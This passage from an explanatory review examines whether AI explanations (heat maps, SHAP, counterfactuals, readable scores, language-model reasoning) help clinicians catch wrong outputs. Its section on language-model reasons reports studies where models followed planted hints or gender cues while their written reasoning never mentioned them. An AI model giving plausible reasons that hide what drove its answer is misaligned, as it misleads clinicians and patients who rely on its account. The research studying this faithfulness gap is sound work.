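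Results also differ between types of model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three tests on heat maps from medical vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. The tests checked whether the maps overlapped with the marked finding more than with control areas, whether they matched outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three.

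### Do heat maps expose wrong readings?

Even a faithful heat map may not help a radiologist decide whether to accept a reading. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained two neural networks on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, so there were many errors to catch.

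For each flagged finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat map was on the chest rather than the image's edges or background. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 50%. At the training hospital, concentration scored 48% for one network and 52% for the other, while the network's own confidence scored 65% and 66%. Adding concentration to an error detector based on confidence did not improve its score by more than about one percentage point at any hospital.

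In Hanoi, concentration was somewhat informative for one of the networks, scoring 62% against 69% for confidence. But adding it to the detector made the detector worse, because more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital and the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. Keeping only the more confident half of this network's flags in Hanoi reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

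This is probably because confident false positives come from something in the chest that looks like disease to the network, so their maps look as sensible as those for true positives. The maps were also imprecise. For 520 findings at Stanford, the map's strongest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other. Points marked by other radiologists fell inside it 89% of the time.

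These results don't contradict the study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps helped radiologists find lung lesions. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists use the maps, and how much a map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure that ignores what the coloured area looks like to an expert. A heat map can direct a radiologist's attention to the right place, but the radiologist still has to check what is there, so a map that looks reasonable is little help to a user who can't read the X-ray.

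### Disagreement between attribution methods

Attribution methods can give different results for the same output even when each is calculated correctly. In the lactate example, a method that adds each input to the baseline by itself gives lactate 15 points. A method that removes each input from the full record gives it 25, because the risk falls from 45% to 20%. SHAP's 20 is the average of the two. Each number correctly measures something slightly different, but a screen that shows "lactate: 20" leaves out what the 20 measures.

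Chapagai and colleagues found that real disagreements between explanation methods depend on the model being explained. In one of their networks, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well about which maps concentrated on the chest (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed less with either (0.06 to 0.45). In the other network, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), and Grad-CAM hardly agreed with either (0.08 to 0.22). So even if two methods agree on one system, a hospital can't assume they will agree on its own.

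Agreement between two explanation methods does not show that a model's output is right, because both methods describe the same model. For example, both could correctly identify lactate as the main factor in a prediction that is wrong.

### Similar past cases

Software can also support an output by showing similar past patients. It turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, measures the distance between the lists and retrieves the nearest cases and their outcomes. The ward alarm might show five earlier patients, four of whom deteriorated within a day.

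Similar cases show real outcomes, so they can be evidence about the disease as well as the model. A physician can check whether the earlier patients resemble the new one in the ways that matter. For example, a patient with kidney failure and one with pneumonia may have similar vital signs but need quite different care. The comparison takes clinical knowledge and time to read the cases. A nurse with one minute will probably see only "four out of five", which is weak evidence because, with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

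The screen usually doesn't show how the developers defined similarity or which cases they left out. If the software retrieves only past patients for whom the alarm was right, it will show five deteriorating patients beside every alert, whether the alert is true or false. This explanation would look impressive but have a strength of 1. Past treatment can also make similar cases misleading. The pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthma patients could have been shown alongside many similar patients who survived, but those patients survived because they had received intensive care.

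### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "had the lactate been normal, there would have been no alert." To find one, the software alters the patient's record and reruns the model until the output changes, usually looking for a small change. Liedeker and colleagues' system for diagnosing blackouts gives one counterfactual for each of the two diagnoses it did not choose.

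With this explanation, the nurse and the physician know which measurement to check. Lactate can rise in a blood sample that waits too long for analysis. If a repeat test comes back normal, the patient no longer meets the conditions for the alert, and the staff have identified a false alarm with one blood test. If the lactate is still high, they know the input was correct, but not whether the patient will deteriorate.

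A user who sees only one counterfactual may overlook others. Suppose the alert sounds at a risk of 30%, a normal lactate would lower this patient's risk to 20%, and a normal respiratory rate would lower it to 25%. Either change would have prevented the alert, but if the screen shows only one, the nurse may conclude that the other measurement didn't matter. Xuan and colleagues add that counterfactuals depend on the developers' decisions about which inputs can change and how inputs relate to each other. The software may change the lactate and leave the other inputs as they were, though a patient with a normal lactate would probably also breathe more slowly.

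The most dangerous mistake is to read a counterfactual as treatment advice. A counterfactual may show that the alarm would stop if the patient's lactate were normal, but lowering the lactate does not necessarily treat whatever raised it.

### Models simple enough to read directly

Some models need no separate explanation because users can follow the calculation. Suppose the ward alarm gave two points for a high lactate, two for a respiratory rate above 24 and one for a fast heart rate, and sounded at four points. A nurse could add up the points and notice, for example, that the alarm had used a respiratory rate from six hours ago. The physician and the manager could read the rules before the hospital switched the alarm on. All three would easily spot a rule that subtracted a point for asthma.

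An explanation of this kind is faithful because it is the model itself. Cinà and colleagues recommend using a simple model wherever possible. They cite a stroke prediction model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to read as conventional clinical scores. They accept that a simpler model sometimes performs worse and think developers should weigh that loss case by case.

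A model that people can read in principle may still be too large to read at the bedside. Liedeker and colleagues class Bayesian networks, which link risk factors, diseases and symptoms by probabilities, as readable models. Their own system is a Bayesian network, but it has 36 variables, and they used LIME and counterfactuals to explain it to doctors.

Readable rules can also be wrong. The patient recovering from a seizure, with a high lactate and fast breathing, would get four points and set off the alarm. The nurse could confirm every step of the sum, and the alert would still be false. The rules don't show how often a four-point alert is correct, so the manager needs a count from past alerts to find out.

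### Reasons written by a language model

A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Developers can ask for the reasons before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought, or after it. Either way, the reasons are generated text, not a record of the model's calculations.

Readers of a written explanation can compare each statement about the patient with the record, and each medical claim with a guideline. Citations like those of CORA, the dermatology system tested by Chanda and colleagues, help readers find the sources faster. A nurse can confirm that the patient has a fever, but a physician has to judge whether the fever and a low platelet count together suggest sepsis, and that takes time. Nobody can tell from the text whether the stated reasons produced the AI's answer.

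In early tests, language models' explanations left out factors that influenced their answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers with biasing details that the explanations never mentioned. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

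Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of faithfulness. They use a second language model to change one concept in a question and record how much the answers shift. They also record how often the explanations include that concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across all the concepts in a question, so a model scores well if its explanations often include the concepts that influenced its answers and seldom include those that did not. On medical questions, they found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

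*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the part of the question behind each one. The researchers blacked out these quotes one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. As with the similar test by Bolla and colleagues, this doesn't prove that the models ignored the other 90% of the quotes.

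Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a sign that many reasons were rationalisations. This evidence is weaker than it seems because only 8 to 14 of each model's answers were wrong to begin with, and the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, lowering accuracy by one to five points.

In their other, more worrying experiment, the researchers added a line to the question that named a wrong option as correct, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half. A clinical note rarely contains such an explicit hint, but it often contains someone's guess at the diagnosis. A model might adopt that guess and justify it from the patient's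 symptoms, and a physician reading the justification would think the model had reached the diagnosis independently.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions and checked whether AI models' reasoning changed with them. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. In 73% of cases across 11 models, neither the reasoning nor the answer took account of the edit.

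Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in almost all of them, so keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. The problem is that the models' reasoning so often did not mention the new detail. A model could take account of a change without repeating the exact word, but a second method, which judged the meaning of the text, gave almost the same figure (74%). Xu and colleagues also deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the 14 models tested this way. However, the models still had the question, so they may have worked out the answer again.

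Asking the model again, or asking a different one, is a poor way to check its reasons. Bolla and colleagues put each question to six models ten times. A model usually repeated its answer, but the concepts it cited in two runs overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average. Pairs of different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared 9% of their cited concepts. Some of the mismatch may come from counting two names for the same finding as different concepts.

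All these medical tests used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls for similar tests on free-text diagnoses, which are closer to what a hospital would use. Xu and colleagues also distinguish decorative reasoning, which did not lead to the answer, from reasoning that misdescribes what led to it. Decorative reasoning may still help a physician who checks its facts and logic.

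### The kinds compared

| Kind of explanation | What a user can check | Who can check it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP, LIME) | Whether the listed measurements are correct, and whether their influence makes clinical sense | Nurse for vital signs; physician for blood tests and clinical sense | True and false alerts with the same measurements get the same scores |
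| Heat map | Whether the coloured area contains an abnormality | Radiologist or another specialist who reads such images | A wrong reading comes with a sensible-looking map |
| Similar past cases | Whether the earlier patients resemble this one, and what happened to them | Physician with time to read the cases | The software shows only cases that agree with it, or past treatment changed the outcomes |
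| Counterfactual | Whether the measurement that would have changed the output is correct | Nurse or physician who can repeat it | A reader takes it as treatment advice or overlooks other measurements |
| Model simple enough to read | The whole calculation, and whether its rules make sense | Nurse for the sum; physician and manager for the rules | A reader mistakes a clear rule for an accurate one |
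| Reasons written by a language model | Statements about the patient, medical claims and citations | Nurse for simple facts; physician with time for the argument | Plausible reasons hide what drove the answer |

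## Is a colleague's explanation a fair yardstick, and is an explanation needed at all?

People who want AI to explain itself often compare it to a colleague, such as a nurse who can tell the physician why she thinks a patient is getting worse. The comparison is useful only if colleagues' explanations help staff tell right judgements from wrong ones, and if software can reproduce what makes those explanations helpful.

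### How clinicians explain judgements to each other

Suppose a nurse on the invented ward phones the physician about a patient. Many hospitals teach staff to make such calls in a set order, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). She reports that the patient is breathing 28 times a minute and had bowel surgery two days ago. She then says she suspects an infection and wants the physician to come now. This order separates what she saw from what she concluded, so the physician can accept the breathing rate and still doubt the infection.

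In a consultation, a clinician asks a specialist a particular question, such as whether a patient's heart is strong enough for an operation. The specialist answers and gives the findings that support the answer. In a second opinion, another clinician judges the whole case again. This works best if the second clinician reaches a conclusion before hearing the first one's, because their agreement is then evidence even if neither gives reasons.

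Shared training keeps these explanations short. The physician knows what the nurse means by "clammy" and which checks she will have made before calling. He can also ask follow-up questions, such as "Is he on morphine?", and the answer may settle the matter faster than anything she chose to mention. If she doesn't know, she can go back to the bed and find out.

The physician also has reasons to believe her that don't depend on her explanation. If seven of her last ten calls were for patients who needed treatment, he will take the next one seriously even if she explains it badly. She is also accountable for the call, so she has a reason to check before making it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, notes that philosophers distinguish trust, which depends on someone's motives, from reliance on something that works. An AI has no motives, so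 clinicians can rely on it but can't trust it in this sense.

### Do clinicians know what drove their judgements?

A colleague can accurately describe the reasons for her judgement only if she knows them. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that clinicians can't always explain their inferences, because they may decide more by experience and intuition than by clear criteria.

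Researchers can estimate what drives clinicians' judgements without asking them. In judgement analysis, clinicians rate many cases, and a regression estimates how much weight they gave each piece of information. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used this method with Irish general practitioners and cases of chronic low back pain. The doctors gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging severity, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. They were also less consistent about future disability, so a reason that fits one disability judgement may not fit the next.

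*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared how much weight nurses gave each vital sign with its weight in a model of how the signs relate to actual risk. In paper-based cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature. In a clinical simulator, they made similar errors but weighted heart rate better. Experienced nurses and students both used more information than they needed.

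These results show what influenced the clinicians, but not whether they knew it. A nurse may know that she relies on temperature and be wrong to do so. To measure her insight, researchers would have to ask her how much weight she gives each sign and compare her answer with the weights in her actual ratings.

Psychologists have found more direct evidence of mistaken reasons outside medicine. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave sincere reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When the researchers later offered the same pair again, people tended to pick the face they had defended. So a reason that someone invents after a choice can still influence their later choices. If a physician says he never sends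 home a patient with a high lactate, colleagues can hold him to that rule even if he didn't use it in his last decision. They would still need to judge whether the rule is a good one.

### Should AI meet the same standard?

The argument for using colleagues as the standard has four steps:

1. Clinicians may act on a colleague's judgement if the colleague can give reasons that others can examine.
2. Examining those reasons helps them catch mistakes.
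3. Advice from software plays the same part in a decision as advice from a colleague.
4. Software should therefore give reasons as good as a colleague's, and nobody should demand better ones.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give the best-known defence of the claim that nobody should demand better reasons from a machine than from a person, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts and principles, not the workings of her brain. They think people affected by automated decisions should have a right to the same practical kind of explanation. By this argument, it would be a double standard to insist that the ward alarm reveal all its calculations.

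People seem to apply a double standard. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide.

But a double standard can be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that it would not be a mistake to want more transparency from AI even if opaque AI were already at least as transparent as people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

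Examining a colleague's reasons can catch some mistakes even if the colleague invented those reasons afterwards, so the objection that this makes colleagues a poor standard is only partly true. The physician can count the patient's breaths whether or not the breathing rate was what first worried the nurse, so her reason can be strong without being faithful.

The claim that software plays the same role as a colleague is weaker. The ward alarm can't answer "Is he on morphine?" A language model can reply, but it may give different reasons each time, as Bolla and colleagues found. It also can't go back to the bed and look at the patient.

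A model that underestimates the danger of pneumonia in asthma patients also endangers patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a physician who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. The model's errors may be unfamiliar too. Staff know that a tired junior doctor may miss something, but few would guess that a model had learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it.

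These differences justify asking more of software, but not necessarily a better explanation for each patient. The hospital can test a model on thousands of past cases, which would be impractical with a physician. This is a more reliable way to find the asthma fault than relying on a physician to notice it in one patient's explanation. The people who choose a system also need to know how its makers built and tested it.

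### Is tested performance enough?

If testing catches such faults better, the hospital may not need explanations at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews 34 papers on this question and finds no consensus and no trend over time. It names the philosopher London as the leading opponent of required explanations. London values accuracy above explainability and argues that this fits evidence-based medicine, in which doctors use treatments that work even if nobody knows how. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* quotes his view that the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". A common example is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about 70 years before anyone understood how it worked.

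Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take a similar position. As Holm reports, they accept that explanations can help developers build fair and reliable systems, but not that an explanation justifies acting on a particular output. They want developers to test a system on many different populations and show that it improves patients' health without disadvantaging marginalised groups.

The comparison with drugs supports testing, but it also shows how much testing the argument requires. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs change with the local patients, equipment and recording habits, so a result from one hospital may not hold in another. A drug trial also measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas counting a model's correct outputs on old records doesn't measure what staff do with those outputs.

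*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* adds the mathematical argument that, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true of models working alone, but a hospital needs good decisions from staff and software together. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90% of cases and staff always follow it, because they have no way to spot its mistakes. An explainable model is right in only 88%, but its rules let staff catch a quarter of its mistakes without rejecting any right outputs. The final decisions are right in 91% of cases with the explainable model and 90% with the opaque one. If the explanations don't help staff catch mistakes, the opaque model is better.

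Clinicians' own demand for explanations is a weak argument either way. Holm quotes the computer scientist Lipton, who imagines a developer complaining that doctors won't accept an unexplained cancer diagnosis from a neural network. But Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies, and in one of them clinicians were generally willing to trust an AI system without fully understanding it. For that study, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a US hospital that used the system to detect sepsis. The interviews can't show whether the system deserved that trust.

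#### Averages and individual patients

Good average performance does not show whether a particular output is right. Suppose 80 of the invented ward's 100 alerts are for medical patients and 20 are for patients just back from surgery. If 28 of the medical alerts and two of the surgical alerts are real, the chance that an alert is real is 35% for a medical patient and 10% for a surgical one. The overall figure of 30% is misleading for both groups.

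The hospital can correct this by counting separately for each group, without any explanation of how the alarm works. But the counts soon become too small. If two of 20 alerts for surgical patients were real, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Each patient also belongs to many groups. A 70-year-old diabetic who has just had surgery could have a different rate as an older patient, as a diabetic and as a surgical patient, and none of the three reflects what the nurse can see at the bedside.

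#### Contesting an output

Patients and staff may also need reasons so they can challenge a decision. Holm discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque AI recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The AI lists the likely side effects, but her physician can't tell her why it ranks this treatment above the others. Holm accepts that a system's tested accuracy can justify some decisions, but argues that it isn't enough for decisions that physician and patient should make together.

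Opponents reply that medicine already asks patients to decide without complete explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* compares opaque AI to a diagnosis of an illness with no known cause, or a diagnosis reached by ruling out everything else. The physician can still use the biopsy, scans and trial results to explain why she agrees with the AI. But this reply fails if the AI's recommendation is her only reason for preferring the treatment, because she could then tell the patient only that the system is usually right.

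Even then, the patient might not need an account of how the software works. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that the patient should understand why it does. Transparency about the algorithm is neither necessary for this nor always sufficient. The woman needs to know how each treatment would affect her chance of survival and her daily life, which a list of the inputs that most influenced the ranking would not tell her.

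Reasons may matter more when people already disagree. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses disputes between families and doctors over whether further treatment is pointless. Families often object that doctors aren't open about what they expect and why they want to stop. The paper suggests that greater accuracy might make up for an AI's opacity, but an accuracy figure is unlikely to reassure a family that doubts the doctors' motives.

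McCradden and Stedman think the clinician, not the software, should supply the reasons for a decision. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* describes their argument that a good decision must be legally defensible and rest on several sources of evidence, including the patient's wishes. They see requiring an explanation of each prediction as a problem, partly because new evidence suggests that such explanations may lead clinicians to make less accurate decisions when the AI is wrong. On this view, a physician who disagrees with the software can challenge it with her own evidence. That works better for a physician who has test results than for a nurse who has only the alert and one minute to consider it.

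### Reliability for patients like this one

There is a middle position between explaining each output and citing the model's overall accuracy. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A physician who takes this view doesn't need to know why the model gave its output, but she does need good grounds for thinking the model is reliable for this kind of patient. Software could provide some of those grounds by showing how often the model was right in similar cases.

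*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 US adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The study did not recruit clinicians, and the task was not medical. Participants read a short table about a person, including age, education and type of work, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

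One group worked alone, and the other four saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One of those four saw only the predictions, one also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, one also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and one also saw the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people. The researchers produced the similar-case figure by training a second model to sort people by where the first one tended to make mistakes. They deliberately made the confidence and similar-case figures misleadingly high for half of the AI's wrong predictions.

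The table shows how often each group was right. It also shows the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with the odds for those who saw only its prediction.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a misleadingly high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
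| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the groups with confidence or similar-case figures did significantly better than the people who worked alone. The gain from similar-case figures was only 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 40. Participants who saw these figures were 2.5 points ahead of those who saw just the prediction, and with about 55 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The comparison with people who worked alone is also not fully randomised, because Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately.

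Participants who saw the similar-case figures followed more of the correct advice. They also followed less of the wrong advice that came with a low figure, but more of the wrong advice that came with a misleadingly high one. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so most of the gain came from accepting correct advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the AI.

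*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for physicians from what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while information about similar past cases did, especially when the AI was "wrong but confident". The figures in the table don't support that last point. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw a high similar-case figure were more likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its prediction. They were less likely to follow it than those who saw its confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Confidence scores also raised accuracy at least as much as similar-case figures did.

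Other experiments also found modest gains from information about reliability. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made more accurate judgements when they saw an AI's prediction, and slightly more accurate ones when they also saw how uncertain it was. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people learned in which kinds of case an AI tended to fail. Where this raised overall accuracy, it was mainly because people relied more on the AI in the other cases. In one bird identification task, however, the warning did help with the AI's mistakes. People could tell two types of woodpecker apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's predictions, and recovered when they were also warned about the fault.

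A nurse can read a line such as "35% of alerts like this were real" in a second, without any knowledge of software. But it gives her nothing to check at the bedside, so it works best alongside a reason she can check. For example, if a newly abnormal breathing rate were four times as common in real alerts as in false ones for both medical and surgical patients, it would raise the chance that an alert is real from 35% to 68% for a medical patient, but only from 10% to 31% for a surgical one. But if the software had already used the breathing rate to decide which past alerts were similar, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

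## How do limited time and expertise constrain the judgement?

A nurse can read a one-line explanation in a second but may not have the minutes needed to check its reasoning at the bedside. Nurses and physicians may also lack the knowledge or equipment to check it. According to one account, people check an AI's output when the effort seems worth it and otherwise accept it, so an explanation helps if it makes checking the output easier than redoing the task.

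### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed and tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspect that explanations did not reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because checking an output took about as much time and effort as doing the task alone. For example, an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal can list the ingredients, but working out the calories of each ingredient is no easier than guessing the total.

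The researchers tested the idea with mazes, because they could vary the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation separately. Online participants had to say which of four exits led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a coloured line showing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

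In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were right more often. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are much harder to follow, people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In another study, 114 people overrelied less when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. People therefore seem to overrely partly by choice, weighing effort against reward.

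Mazes are much easier to check than patients, though, because anyone can see that a route is wrong if it goes through a wall. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. They listed 29 comparisons from published experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The one medical task on the list, about treating sepsis, was among the 21. This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld could see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Doing better than both the person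 and the AI alone is also a stricter test than helping a user catch some mistakes.

An explanation can sometimes reveal a serious fault, such as a lung cancer reading based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because a wrong output often comes with a credible reason. A correct output can also come with a bad reason, so a user who notices one still has to do the whole task and saves no time. Predictions are even harder to check, because nothing on the ward alarm's screen can prove that a patient will deteriorate tonight.

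A choice between diagnoses also takes a lot of work to verify. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the AI has to name the nearest. A line to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld expect the explanation to help only if it draws all three routes. Similarly, a physician who reads the evidence for pneumonia can't tell whether heart failure fits better unless the software also shows the evidence for heart failure.

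### Ten alerts in half an hour

Suppose the nurse on the invented ward has ten alerts, seven of them false, and 30 minutes to spare. She calls the physician about every alert she hasn't shown to be false. A full check, in which she examines the patient and reads the chart, takes six minutes and catches 90% of the false alerts she checks. Checking only what the explanation points to takes three minutes and catches 60%.

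| | Full check | Check guided by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per alert | 6 | 3 |
| Alerts checked in 30 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| False alerts among them, on average | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share of those that she catches | 90% | 60% |
| False alerts caught | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The guided check is better for the ward because it reaches all ten patients, although it is worse for any one of them. It loses this advantage if it catches less than 45% of the seven false alerts, which is also about 3.2. Below that rate, the explanation does harm even if every reason it gives is accurate.

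The result also depends on how much time she has. With a full hour, she could examine all ten patients properly and catch 6.3 false alerts. If she still used the check guided by the explanation because it was on the screen, she would catch two fewer.

Either check could also lead her to dismiss a real alert, and a hospital that counted only unnecessary calls would not detect this. The guided check spares the physician about one unnecessary call for every ten alerts. If missing a deteriorating patient is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary call, this gain disappears once the guided check makes her dismiss 2% more of the real alerts than the full check would.

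### Minutes per decision

The panel that Kyrimi and colleagues consulted rated it desirable but not essential that an explanation fit the time the user has, yet some decisions leave no time for one. Hicks and colleagues asked 54 doctors about heat maps for software that finds polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. One doctor commented that "we do not have enough time to check the explanation during colonoscopy", the examination in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel. Most of the 54 wanted explanations both during and after the procedure, but they were judging ten still images in an online survey, so their answers don't show whether they could use explanations while steering a camera. A heat map may not save time during a colonoscopy, because the doctor can look straight at the suspicious tissue.

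Using the software also takes time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) draws on data from clinicians who diagnosed cases with and without an AI that read X-rays. The clinicians took longer on average with the AI, partly because they had to review its output and enter information. On the invented ward, if the nurse needs one extra minute per alert to open the explanation, her guided check takes four minutes and she catches 3.2 false alerts instead of 4.2, which is no more than she catches with the full check.

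Even an explanation that fits into the available time may not improve the decision. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a tool that shows a patient's key measurements when the user clicks on a point in time, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Overall, they took about as long with the tool as without it, and they became significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. A study this small could easily miss a real gain in accuracy, but checking may also have reassured the clinicians without exposing more mistakes.

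The maze studies varied effort and reward but not the time people had, so they don't establish what happens under a deadline. A nurse with one minute can't do a three-minute check, however much she wants to be right.

### Attention and alert load

Even a nurse who has three minutes to check an alert may not do so, especially if checks seldom find anything. When seven in ten alerts are false, a nurse using the guided check catches a false one about every seven minutes. If a better alarm cut that rate to one in 20, the nurse would catch one every 100 minutes. A nurse who checks for an hour and finds nothing has good reason to stop, and the remaining false alerts will then get through. More accurate software can therefore make staff worse at catching its mistakes, though it makes fewer of them.

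Too many false alerts cause a different problem, as with the Danish heart-rhythm alarm that staff chose not to use. If the ward produced 20 alerts in the half hour instead of ten, the nurse would have time for a guided check of only ten. She would call the physician about all ten of the others, although about seven would be false. A higher alarm threshold or a second nurse would probably help more than a better explanation.

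A hospital may not be able to rely on its more conscientious staff to check anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much their participants enjoyed difficult thinking, and found no clear sign that this trait changed the effect of explanations in the largest mazes. An exploratory analysis did find such a sign in the medium ones, so personality may matter only when the task isn't too tiring. Nurses have much stronger reasons to be careful than 50 cents, and the maze results can't show how far professional responsibility makes up for fatigue.

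### Clinical knowledge

Someone who can't solve a problem may still recognise the right answer. Fok and Weld compare AI advice to the group problem solving studied by Laughlin and Adamopoulos. For a member with the right answer to convince the group, the others must know enough to recognise it, and that member must have time to demonstrate it. To recognise a correct diagnosis of heart failure, a nurse doesn't have to be able to make it herself, but she does have to know whether swollen ankles are evidence of the condition.

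General medical training may not be enough to judge an explanation. In one set of interviews, 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany discussed software meant to detect cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and often fat, from combined PET and CT scans of people with lung cancer. They saw a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient, which listed the measurements of muscles, organs and body fat that had most influenced the result. Seven said they were familiar with these measurements and five said partly familiar, but ten said they couldn't use them to judge whether the result was valid. The two who said they could both worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that reads such scans.

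Some clinicians who had called the measurements familiar knew little more than their names. Any doctor knows what a pancreas is, but few know what its size on a scan indicates about weight loss. The oncologists and palliative care doctors who treat these patients therefore couldn't use the explanation, and the specialists who could use it don't normally meet the patients. Sending the treating doctors the explanation with the scan report may not help because, according to one nuclear medicine specialist, colleagues mostly read only the conclusion. The interviews used one made-up case and recorded what the clinicians thought they could do. They didn't test whether the two specialists would have spotted a wrong result.

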